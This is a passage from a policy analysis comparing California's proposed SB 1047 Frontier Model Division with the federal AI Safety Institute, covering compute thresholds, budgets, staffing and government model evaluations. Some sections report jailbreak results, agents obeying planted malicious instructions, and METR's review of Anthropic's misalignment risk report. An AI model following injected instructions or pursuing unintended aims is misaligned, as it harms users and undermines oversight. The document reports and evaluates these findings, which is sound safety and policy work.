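Writing safety guidance would have required still more, because the Division would have had to identify practices that prevent catastrophes in a field where, as Anthropic objected, nobody had yet settled on any. The Division could have relied heavily on federal work. The final bill required GovOps to do so by making its guidance and audit rules at least consistent with guidance from the Institute and NIST. Federal work would therefore have supplied much of the technical content for both, and the Institute's advice, which developers were otherwise free to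 ignore, would have set a minimum for California's binding audit rules.

### Updating the compute threshold

The hardest job would have been deciding which models the law should cover. GovOps would have had to set two computing thresholds every year, one for training a new model and one for fine-tuning an existing one. The final bill required thresholds that captured the models posing a "significant risk" of critical harm. If GovOps had missed the first deadline of January 1, 2027, the original threshold of 10^26 operations would have stayed in force until it acted. The agency would be finishing its first update now if Newsom had signed the bill.

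More computing generally produces a more capable model, but *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper on AI regulation, calls the amount of computing "an imperfect proxy for risk". The proxy gets worse as training methods improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less computing. The Assembly privacy committee foresaw this problem in June 2024, when the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing set as the bill's threshold. The committee thought that a model trained with that much computing might one day be able to cause a critical harm.

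Training methods have since improved a great deal. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that many had used far fewer. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN wrote that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the company's largest models could still have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

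A regulator limited to models trained with more than 10^26 operations could not have required a safety protocol, an audit or an incident report for most of the models that a leading developer released in 2026, though it would probably have covered a few of the largest. It might have believed it was overseeing frontier models while many of the models people used fell outside its rules.

The problem also grows quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that rate held from 2024, a level of ability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in 2025 and 2.8 × 10^24 in 2026. An annual update could keep up with this, but only if the agency could lower the threshold far enough.

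SB 1047 would have made it difficult for GovOps to cover more new models by lowering the compute threshold, because a new model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and GovOps could not change this condition. A training run of 10^26 operations costs exactly $100 million when computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations. At that price or lower, every model below 10^26 operations would cost too little for the law to cover, so lowering the threshold would have no effect. At $2, GovOps could have covered models down to 5 × 10^25 operations. At 50 cents, a model would need more than 2 × 10^26 operations to meet the cost condition, so even the original threshold would have no effect. As computing became cheaper, GovOps could still have raised the threshold, but lowering it would have brought in fewer models and eventually none. The committee had recognised that the legislature might one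 day have to change the cost condition.

The agency would also have lacked evidence about models below the threshold. The bill required it to consider how much computing had gone into *covered* models that seemed likely to cause critical harm. Developers did not have to report to the state on models below the threshold, so information about those models would have had to come from elsewhere, such as the Institute's tests or published research.

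The benchmark clause in the spring versions of the bill would have partly solved this problem by also covering models that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. It could have covered the Claude models that McCandlish described. But that level of performance was fixed, and if efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, small companies would soon have been training models that reached it. The Division would then have had to sort through many models that were no longer near the frontier.

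Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses another measure, pretraining loss, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). It shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November 2026 that developers use it to set common limits on how fast they advance. Unlike an operations count, pretraining loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods, but it does not reflect what a model later learns through reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve scientific problems and write code. A state agency would also depend on developers to report it.

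No single number avoids these problems, so a regulator that wants its threshold to track how dangerous models are needs regular evidence of what models of different sizes can do. It can run evaluations itself or get the results from someone who does. Setting the threshold came closer than any of the Division's other duties to requiring a testing laboratory, which the bill did not provide.

California still has the same difficulty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) called SB 53, a 2025 law, "much narrower than its predecessor", but the law kept the figure of 10^26 operations. From 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definition each year, but only the legislature can make them. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall outside that definition too.

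### The Institute's assignments

The Institute's strategic plan of May 2024 gave it three main tasks: testing advanced models, including before their release; writing guidelines for developers on testing and reducing risks; and researching better methods for both. This combination suits a new field, because staff who run a test discover its faults and can apply what they learn to the next guideline. The Division would have had to write guidance without that experience.

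President Biden gave the Institute more specific assignments in a national security memorandum of October 24, 2024. The memorandum made the Institute the government's main point of contact with AI companies for voluntary testing before and after release. If companies cooperated, the Institute had 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests had to examine a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, to carry out malicious acts on its own, and to automate the development of other models with such abilities.

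The memorandum set the same 180-day deadline for guidance on how developers should test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risk of misuse and check that their safeguards worked. The Institute also had to develop or recommend benchmarks for science, mathematics, programming and general reasoning. It was to report to the President within 270 days, and every year after that, on its findings, whether the models it had assessed needed further safeguards, and how good its testing methods were. The 180-day deadline fell in April 2025 and the 270-day deadline in July 2025, both under the next president.

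Other agencies kept the most sensitive work. The Department of Energy led on nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency was to develop the ability to run classified tests of cyber capabilities, in coordination with the Institute. The Institute's testing was unclassified. It was one of several federal testers, but it was the one that dealt with the companies.

If the Institute or another agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the Institute would tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk. The developer could reject the advice. The Institute could not force a company to provide a model, penalise it for refusing, or block a release, even if its tests found serious risks.

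The federal government had one compulsory rule in 2024. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make companies report their largest training runs and the results of their own safety tests to the Department of Commerce. The order did not make the Institute responsible for enforcing the rule. Like SB 1047, it required companies to provide information but left government testing of their models to voluntary agreement.

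| Task or power | Division (July 2024 text) | State bodies in the final SB 1047 | Institute (late 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models | No | None | Yes, if the developer agreed |
| Obtain safety documents | Yes, by law | Attorney General, by law | Only by agreement |
| Write safety guidance | Yes; developers had to consider it | GovOps, with the Board's approval | Yes; voluntary |
| Oversee auditors | Guidance only | GovOps, through binding rules | No |
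| Change the compute threshold | Yes, from 2027 | GovOps, with the Board's approval | No |
| Penalise developers | No; the Attorney General could sue | Attorney General, after harm or an imminent threat | No |
| Block a release | No; the Attorney General could go to court | Attorney General, through a court | No |

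## Budgets and staff

California last estimated that the Division and its Board would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. Congress gave the Institute $10 million in 2024. The Division, which would only have read developers' documents, might therefore have had nearly as much money as the Institute, which tested their models.

### What California expected the Division to cost

The first estimate came from the Department of Technology, where the bill originally placed the Division. The Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis of May 2024, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), put the department's start-up costs at more than $7 million and its later costs at more than $9 million a year. The department wanted two temporary project managers and 24 permanent staff. But these people would have built and run CalCompute as well as the Division, and the analysis did not give separate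 figures for the two.

The committee amended the bill on May 16 to remove several of the Division's responsibilities, and its revised analysis included no figures. By August the Division had moved to GovOps, and the Assembly Appropriations Committee listed the costs separately. GovOps expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the Division and the Board, but the analysis did not include the number of staff this would pay for. The Department of Technology expected CalCompute to need 16 posts and about $7.4 million a year once it was running.

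Subtracting the August figures for CalCompute from the May totals leaves eight posts and a little over $1.6 million a year, which is a rough estimate of what the department planned for the Division. This assumes that the department's plans for CalCompute did not change between May and August, which is plausible because both estimates include the two temporary posts and start-up costs of just over $7 million.

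GovOps's range is at least three times that amount. The duties and the Board that legislators added in June explain part of the difference. GovOps may also have included work that the Division no longer had to do. The August analysis still listed accrediting auditors among the Division's duties, although the July text had replaced this with guidance. The top of GovOps's range was twice the bottom, so GovOps does not seem to have settled on a size for the office.

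After legislators dropped the Division, the Assembly's analysis described GovOps's remaining costs as "unknown but potentially significant". The agency had taken over the Division's most technical work, so it would still have had to pay for specialists.

These sums were small for California, whose General Fund budget for 2026–27 is about $251.5 billion. But the Assembly committee also cited a forecast that the General Fund would run short by tens of billions of dollars over the next several years. Any new office would have had to compete with existing programmes for money.

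State estimates for technical projects can also be badly wrong. California's Office of Emergency Services, which now handles incident reports under SB 53, began seeking money for a new 911 telephone system in 2018. It expected to finish by 2022 at a five-year cost of $132 million. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the state has spent $456.6 million since 2019, and the office now expects to finish in 2030. A small review office is much simpler than a telephone network, but GovOps was estimating the cost of a kind of office that no state had run before.

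### How developers would have paid

Under the July 2024 version of the bill in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the Division could charge developers fees, including one for submitting a certification of compliance. The fees had to cover, but not exceed, the reasonable costs of running the Division and the Board. They would go into a new Frontier Model Division Programs Fund, but the Division could spend the money only after the Legislature appropriated it.

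California usually sets fees high enough to cover the full cost of regulating an industry, as its Legislative Analyst's Office has pointed out. Fees would have spared the Division from relying on general taxes every year, but it would still have depended on the Legislature, which could have left the money in the fund.

California has also borrowed from such funds. Its Unfair Competition Law Fund holds penalties from consumer protection cases, which the Attorney General can use to investigate and prosecute more such cases. The state borrowed $130 million from it for the General Fund in 2024–25 and $150 million in 2025–26, with no mandatory repayment date. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee reported that the fund's balance would fall from $216 million at the end of 2024–25 to $1.9 million in 2026–27.

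The Division would also have needed staff to write guidance and regulations before it had any developers to charge for certifications. The July text required a developer to submit its first certification within 30 days of releasing a covered model, and no existing model appeared to qualify in August 2024. The Assembly committee listed the cost of setting up and running the Division as a General Fund expense.

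The limit on fees would also have made it hard for the Division to grow into a testing laboratory, because testing was not among its duties and a developer could have argued that the fees could not pay for it. The fees did not clearly cover lawsuits either. The Assembly committee expected enforcement to cost the state's Department of Justice from the high hundreds of thousands to the low millions of dollars a year, also largely from the General Fund.

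A later proposal, for a ballot initiative to create a California AI Safety Commission, dealt with some of these problems. The commission could investigate and audit companies, certify independent evaluators, issue emergency orders and, in limited circumstances, delay an expansion of a model's capabilities. In January 2026 the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that it would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, including hiring technical experts. Companies would pay registration fees and an annual charge of up to 0.5% of their California revenue, or up to $10 million for a company with $2 billion in revenue there. In some cases the annual charge would instead be based on a company's research spending in the state.

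If registration fees were too low to set up the commission, the state could lend it up to $10 million at interest. The Division had no such start-up loan. Judging by the estimate, a regulator with real technical powers might cost California several times what GovOps expected to spend on the Division.

### The cost of carrying out SB 53

The July 2025 version of SB 53, a more recent California bill, would have had the state collect information from developers without testing their models. The Attorney General would have received reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of audits. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 53* (2025) reported that the Department of Justice expected to need eight positions, at a cost of about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, including outside consultants.

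The eight employees would have been lawyers, analysts, information technology specialists and legal secretaries in the department's consumer protection section. The consultants might have brought AI expertise, but the department did not plan to employ any AI researchers. It also said it could not carry out the bill without new money.

Late amendments gave some of the work to the Office of Emergency Services, which would set up a way for developers and the public to report incidents, and for developers to submit confidential summaries of their risk assessments. The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed eight posts and $2.2 million for the Department of Justice, falling to $2.1 million a year, and two posts and $618,000 a year for Emergency Services. The total was ten posts and about $2.8 million in the first year.

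A Senate subcommittee left both requests undecided on March 5, 2026. The Legislature passed its main budget in June. A list of later changes to that budget in the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Agenda* (2026) does not mention SB 53, but this does not show whether the main budget included the money. If it did, California would be spending about half of GovOps's lowest estimate for the Division and the Board, with staff spread across two agencies that mainly do other work.

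### The Institute's money

The Institute began with no budget of its own. In January 2024 a bipartisan group of senators asked for $10 million to help set it up, and Congress agreed to that amount. In April 2023, before the Institute existed, Anthropic had called for $15 million to fund NIST's work on measuring AI and setting standards, VentureBeat reported.

NIST had about 3,400 employees and a budget of just over $1.6 billion, but it was widely thought to be underfunded for its many duties. The Institute's $10 million was about 0.6% of that budget, though the Institute could draw on an established agency. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, told legislators it would have to form an entirely new team for the Division.

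In July 2024 NIST began receiving money from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government. The fund's page *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* describes a $10 million investment in building evaluation tools, testing models and their safeguards, and developing good practice. NIST had committed about $6.2 million of it when the fund last updated the page. The investment equalled a year of the Institute's funding from Congress, but it was a one-time award, and NIST had to repay at least part of it.

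Organisations paid $1,000 a year to join the Institute's consortium, so its roughly 280 members would have contributed about $280,000, roughly the cost of one employee. Their expertise was more useful to the Institute than their fees. The Institute could also gain expertise by funding outside research, but this carried political risks. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties criticised NIST for failing to announce a competitive process for its planned research grants. They were particularly concerned about a partnership with the RAND Corporation, a think tank with ties to the AI industry.

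President Biden's 2025 budget request sought nearly $50 million for the Institute, but its funding did not reach that level. In November 2026 the centre that succeeded it was still receiving $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). By then the centre was running much longer tests on more capable models than in 2024. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

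The same report put the centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies about $80 million a year for the UK institute. In early 2024, Rumman Chowdhury had told VentureBeat that Britain had $100 million available while the US institute had nothing.

The size of this gap weakens OpenAI's argument that state offices would dilute federal expertise. If California had given the Institute the $10 million a year that the Division would have cost at the top of GovOps's range, the Institute's budget would have doubled, to about a quarter of the UK institute's. That would have helped, but Congress could have done much more for federal testing by matching British spending than California could have by staying out of the field.

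| Body or law | Yearly cost | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Division and CalCompute (May 2024 estimate) | More than $9 million | 24 |
| Division and Board (August 2024 estimate) | $5 million to $10 million | Not stated |
| SB 53, two state agencies (2026–27 proposal) | About $2.8 million | 10 |
| Proposed California AI Safety Commission (2026 estimate) | Tens of millions | Not stated |
| Federal centre (2026) | $10 million | Not stated |
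| UK institute (2026) | About $80 million | Not stated |

The federal budget also limits how many people the centre can employ. At $250,000 per post, about what California expected to pay under SB 53, $10 million would support 40 people and leave nothing for equipment or computing. NIST as a whole spent about $470,000 per employee in early 2024, including the cost of its laboratories and grants. At that rate, $10 million would support about 21 people. These are estimates, and the centre could also borrow staff from elsewhere in government, but 20 to 40 people would be a small team for the work it has been assigned.

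### Salaries and hiring

California's Department of Technology told the Assembly committee that private employers often paid generative AI specialists two or three times as much as the state did. They could also offer bonuses and shares. The committee expected GovOps to have the same difficulty hiring.

Encina Advisors' *Economic Analysis* (2024) of SB 1047, published through the California Chamber of Commerce, reports that private wages averaged $215,968 in 2023 in one California research industry that it describes as related to AI. The Chamber opposed the bill, but the larger problem is that the industry includes many kinds of scientific and engineering research. Few of its more than 111,000 employees in the state would have been building frontier models, so the average probably understates the pay the Division would have had to compete with.

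The Institute faced a similar problem, because the main federal pay scale stopped at $191,900 in 2024, below even that average. In December 2023 the Office of Personnel Management gave federal agencies one hiring advantage by letting them recruit certain AI specialists directly, without the usual ranking of candidates. This sped up hiring but did not raise salaries.

SB 1047 did not give the Division comparable help. The July text let the Governor appoint an executive officer for the Board, but it did not let the Division set its own salaries or bypass ordinary state hiring. Fees from developers could in principle have covered higher pay, since the companies could easily afford them, but the Division would still have needed permission to offer it.

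The state planned to make up for this with consultants. In its first-year estimate for CalCompute, the Department of Technology allowed nearly twelve times as much for consultants as for staff. Consultants can start quickly and charge market rates, which suits a short job such as designing the first version of a rule. But the Division would have had to compare certifications from year to year and notice when a developer's testing had become weaker. A consultant who leaves after six months takes away much of the knowledge needed for this, and may go on to work for one of the developers.

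The department told the Senate committee that it needed its own experts for proper oversight, and described consultants as a source of expertise "in the short-term". The American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group that wanted changes to the bill, worried about scarce enforcement budgets and asked legislators to prohibit conflicts of interest in the Division. A strict ban would have made the Division more trustworthy, but it would also have excluded some of the few people with the right experience.

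### An illustration: a ten-person Division

The estimate for SB 53 makes it possible to work out roughly what a small Division might have cost. The calculation assumes ten employees and five developers that share the cost equally:

- $2 million a year ÷ 8 posts = $250,000 per post
- $250,000 × 10 posts = $2.5 million a year
- $2.5 million ÷ 5 developers = $500,000 per developer

The total is a quarter of the Institute's $10 million. Each developer's fee would be less than 0.5% of the computing cost of training one covered model, since the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

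The estimate of $250,000 per post could be too high or too low. It includes consultants, so the employees alone would cost less. But the Department of Justice was planning to hire lawyers and analysts, and AI specialists would cost more. If every post cost two or three times as much, to match the pay gap that the Department of Technology described, the Division would need $5 million to $7.5 million a year. That falls within GovOps's range and would raise the fee to between $1 million and $1.5 million per developer.

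The fee also depends on how many developers pay it. With only two paying, the original fee would rise from $500,000 to $1.25 million. Fewer companies might have paid than legislators expected, since most of Anthropic's recent models fall below the computing threshold. A company that spends more than $100 million on one training run could still pay such a fee without much trouble.

California could therefore have afforded a competent review office. With ten staff, the office could have assigned two people to each of five developers, and they could have read every safety protocol closely if some of them had experience running evaluations. They could not also have written private hacking tasks, tested models for biological risks and repeated the work for each new release. That work would have required a budget closer to the tens of millions estimated for the proposed commission, and permission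 to pay salaries that the state's ordinary rules did not allow.

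## Expertise in testing models

The Institute and its British counterpart jointly tested two models before their release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released October 22, 2024) and OpenAI's o1 (released December 5, 2024), and published a report on each in late 2024. The two reports are the best record of what the Institute's staff could do when it was about a year old, and of how much they relied on others.

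### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The testers compared the new Claude with its predecessor from June and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. All three were already public, so the comparison helped show whether the new Claude would add to the abilities already available to anyone.

For biology, the Institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, which PhD-level biologists had also answered. It chose 1,166 questions from five of the eight categories. Claude narrowly beat the biologists on DNA and protein sequences, but only with software tools. It matched them on reading tables and did clearly worse on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. The Institute preferred practical questions because models already matched experts on textbook knowledge. It did not ask about biological weapons, so the results are only indirect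 evidence about that danger.

The Institute's 40 public hacking challenges came from four professional competitions, whose organisers had recorded how long the fastest human team took on each challenge. Every model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest team more than 75 minutes. Halving the message limit lowered Claude's success rate by less than 1%, so longer attempts would probably not have helped much.

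The UK institute had a person help Claude with three of the institute's hacking tasks that the model had failed alone. In one, Claude reliably found two of three security flaws but could not exploit the third, even with hints. In another, a tester supplied the right strategy and part of the code, but Claude still could not write a working attack. In the last, Claude made a correct plan for attacking a network but could not carry it out. Unlike a percentage of solved tasks, these trials show which steps the model could not complete.

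The Institute also asked the models to improve nine machine-learning programs, such as one that identifies marine wildlife in photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant matching the best human result. Claude averaged 57% and the best comparison model 48%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The UK institute used 14 tasks of its own in software, AI development and general reasoning.

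US AISI and UK AISI had only a "limited period of access" before the model's release, and did not publish how long it was. They wrote that more time, more money and a wider range of software tools around the model would have supported firmer conclusions.

### The test of o1

The second test covered biology, hacking and software, but not safeguards. The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. It also often made mistakes when it called software tools or formatted its answers. Staff changed the prompts and added ways for the model to recover from errors, then ran the full set of tests. Some faults remained, so they worked on those and repeated the tests. Less careful testers might have stopped after the first run and underestimated o1's abilities.

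OpenAI's o1 solved every one of the Institute's hacking challenges that any comparison model solved, and three more, all in cryptography. It did somewhat worse than the new Claude on the British tasks. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* concludes that o1 was largely on a par with the other models, except that it was better at cryptography.

| Task set | New Claude | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
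|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking, technical non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning programs | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The new Claude was also a comparison model for o1, so its two sets of scores show how much the results depended on the test itself. At apprentice level, it solved 36% of 14 tasks in the first test and 46% of 13 in the second. Its score on the machine-learning programs fell from 57% to 49% or less after the Institute changed the limits on messages and running time. Anthropic might have altered the model slightly before release, but changes of eight or ten points are as large as many gaps between models in the table.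 The tests could show that no model was far ahead but could not rank the models reliably.

The o1 report is also inconsistent. Its summary gives o1 a score of 46% on the apprentice tasks, but its results section and NIST's web page both give 36%.

The Institute revised its biology questions between the two tests. In November it had suggested replacing multiple-choice questions with open ones, because a model can sometimes find the right answer by ruling out the others. By December it had converted 200 questions about DNA and protein sequences. The models generally scored lower on the open versions, so the multiple-choice format had made them look better than they were. Staff who read the answers noticed that many of o1's mistakes were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379 for the length of a DNA fragment, and the new format counted these near misses as complete failures.

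OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) mentions the two institutes' tests but does not include their results.

### British, federal and private expertise

Most of the original test material came from the UK institute, which had commissioned or written the 32 private hacking tasks, the scale of hacking skill, the 14 software and reasoning tasks, and the private jailbreaks. The Institute built its published tests on public benchmarks. It fixed faults in them, rewrote instructions, added the biology tools and analysed the results. This work takes skill, but the Institute had not yet published a substantial benchmark of its own. It also ran its hacking and machine-learning tests on Inspect, free software that the UK institute had developed.

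According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK institute had been evaluating frontier models since November 2023, the month the US government announced its own institute. The UK share of the 2024 work may have been even larger than the reports show, because the UK institute did not publish its biology results.

That autumn the two institutes also worked with Singapore's on a pilot test of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, to learn how to run the same test in different countries. NIST acknowledged that two of the three benchmarks, on school mathematics and reading comprehension, were probably too easy to show differences between leading models.

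The Institute's two technical leaders in 2024 had experience in government measurement work and frontier AI research. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, was an engineer who had spent more than twenty years at NIST, where she worked on measuring fingerprint quality and led the writing of its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Paul Christiano, who joined in April as head of AI safety, had led research at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, then founded the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, whose evaluation team became METR. In her June 2024 slides, Elizabeth Kelly, the Institute's director, described the rest of the team as coming from "frontier labs, academia, and government".

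The Institute could also call on specialists elsewhere in the federal government. For the o1 test, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the models' hacking attempts and, according to US AISI and UK AISI, advised on how realistic the challenges were and what the models' strengths and weaknesses might mean for real attacks. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. In November 2024 the Institute set up a task force on national security testing, whose members included the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories. This gave the Institute a way to consult nuclear specialists, although neither of the 2024 reports includes a nuclear test.

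This help largely made up for the use of public hacking challenges. A university could have run the same 40 challenges and obtained similar scores, but it could not have asked the National Security Agency what those scores meant for a real operation. California could have asked only if the federal government had agreed to help.

### Evaluations from 2025 to 2026

The Institute's later public reports are mainly about Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of these were private tests it had built with universities and other federal agencies, a clear advance on 2024. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers also planted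 malicious instructions in material that agents handled for users. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the leading American models.

The evaluation also counted how often models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives. In November, the Institute applied an expanded version of this test to Kimi K2 Thinking (NIST, 2025). This work followed from President Trump's AI Action Plan. It has little to do with hacking or biological weapons, but it takes up the same small staff's time.

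By April 2026, when the Institute tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, its methods had improved further. It chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, so it could not pick the ones on which the Chinese model did badly. It ran the model on rented cloud computers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It had also built PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives the following scores for two tests of software engineering:

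- On SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%.
- On PortBench, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 by seven points on the public test and by 34 on PortBench. The gap may have widened because DeepSeek V4 had seen material from the public test in training, or because PortBench requires different skills. In either case, anyone relying on the public test would have badly underestimated GPT-5.5's lead.

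To combine scores from many tests, the Institute borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. It assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. Staff find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then convert ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

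With this method the Institute estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, whereas DeepSeek's own results had suggested about two months. A single score is useful for this comparison but less so for judging danger, because a model can be average overall and unusually good at hacking. The Institute therefore reported overall ability and hacking ability separately when it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as comparable to an American model from December 2025 in overall ability, but to one from February 2026 in hacking.

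The Institute was also getting faster. It finished the GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release. In July 2026 it and the UK institute published hacking results for Kimi K3 a week after that model came out. The speed made the assessment less thorough, since they estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The two institutes labelled the assessment preliminary and gave their estimate for Kimi K3 a wider margin of error.

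There is much less public evidence of how well the Institute tests new American models. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a deeplearning.ai newsletter article, reports that leading American companies agreed in May 2026 to submit models for testing before release. But NIST's list of the Institute's work includes no later report like those on Claude and o1. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents about the arrangement.

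NIST also tests AI outside the Institute. In July 2026 its Information Technology Laboratory opened a platform where developers can volunteer models for tests on data that the models have not seen. The first three tasks in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of these tasks measures the ability to cause a catastrophe, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes the platform as focused on safety analysis. The platform is closer to NIST's long-running tests of facial recognition. Its most relevant feature for frontier testing is that it keeps the test data away from developers.

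The Institute's newest chemistry test shows how it can draw on expertise outside its staff. In October 2026 Scale AI, a San Francisco company that builds AI tests, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level training checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time; the best was right about 67% of the time. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway.

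According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale had the staff and experience to build the test. The two had announced their partnership in February 2025, so the first benchmark took about 20 months. Scale says it could repeat the process in any field the government cares about. A state could sign a similar contract, but it would need someone who knew which dangers to test for.

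### What California could draw on

California's Department of Technology, where SB 1047 first placed the Division, mostly had experience buying and running computer systems. It also set up protected environments where state agencies could try generative AI, under an executive order Governor Newsom signed in September 2023. Staff learn from that work to check whether a tool is accurate and secure enough for a government office. Frontier testing requires a different skill, which is finding the most harmful thing a model can do for a determined user.

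Researchers elsewhere in the state had far more relevant experience. A Stanford University team turned the 40 competition challenges into Cybench, a benchmark for AI models, and another Stanford team created the machine-learning tasks the Institute used in 2024. FutureHouse, a San Francisco nonprofit, wrote the biology questions. The Center for AI Safety, also in San Francisco, helped create HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests the Institute used to test Claude's safeguards. Californians had therefore created, or helped create, every benchmark used for the Institute's published results in the two joint tests.

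Stanford is a private university, but the University of California has comparable expertise. Researchers at its Berkeley campus built CyberGym, a 2025 benchmark that asks models to reproduce known flaws in real software, and the campus has a centre that studies how to keep AI under human control. The state could have paid the university to write private tests. It would have had to plan for doctoral students leaving when they graduated, and for conflicts of interest among professors who advised or had invested in AI companies. The tests would also have had to stay secret, which is difficult for academics because they build their careers on publishing.

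The national laboratories at Livermore and Berkeley are in California but belong to the federal government. Lawrence Livermore designs nuclear weapons and has specialists in biological threats. Lawrence Berkeley does unclassified science, including genomics. The University of California manages the Berkeley laboratory and is a partner in the company that runs Livermore, but this does not let the state assign work to their scientists. Outside customers can pay for projects if the Department of Energy approves them, but state officials would have needed federal clearances to read anything classified. In practice, these laboratories gave the Institute an advantage over the Division.

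Private evaluators were easier to hire. METR and Scale AI were both nearby, and Inspect is free to download. With a few good people to write the contracts and judge the work, California could probably have tested models' hacking or software skills as well as the Institute did in 2024. The Institute had developed that ability within about a year, with a lot of British help. Biological and nuclear risks would have been much harder to test for, because the state had no equivalent of the federal specialists.

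### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The Division's actual task was to review developers' safety documents, and METR did very similar work in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the argument for that claim.

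METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

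A small office with staff of this quality could have been very useful to California. It could have told the Attorney General that a developer's conclusion was probably right but its stated reasons were weak. An official who only checked that the document was complete would have missed this, and an outside expert who had only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

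But METR could not establish that the models were safe, and its best guess would be hard to use in court. To show that a developer had released a model with an "unreasonable risk", the state would have needed firmer evidence than an expert's doubts about the developer's methods. A review like this also goes out of date quickly. If reviewers think a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, someone has to repeat the assessment whenever a more capable model arrives.

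### Why testing has become harder

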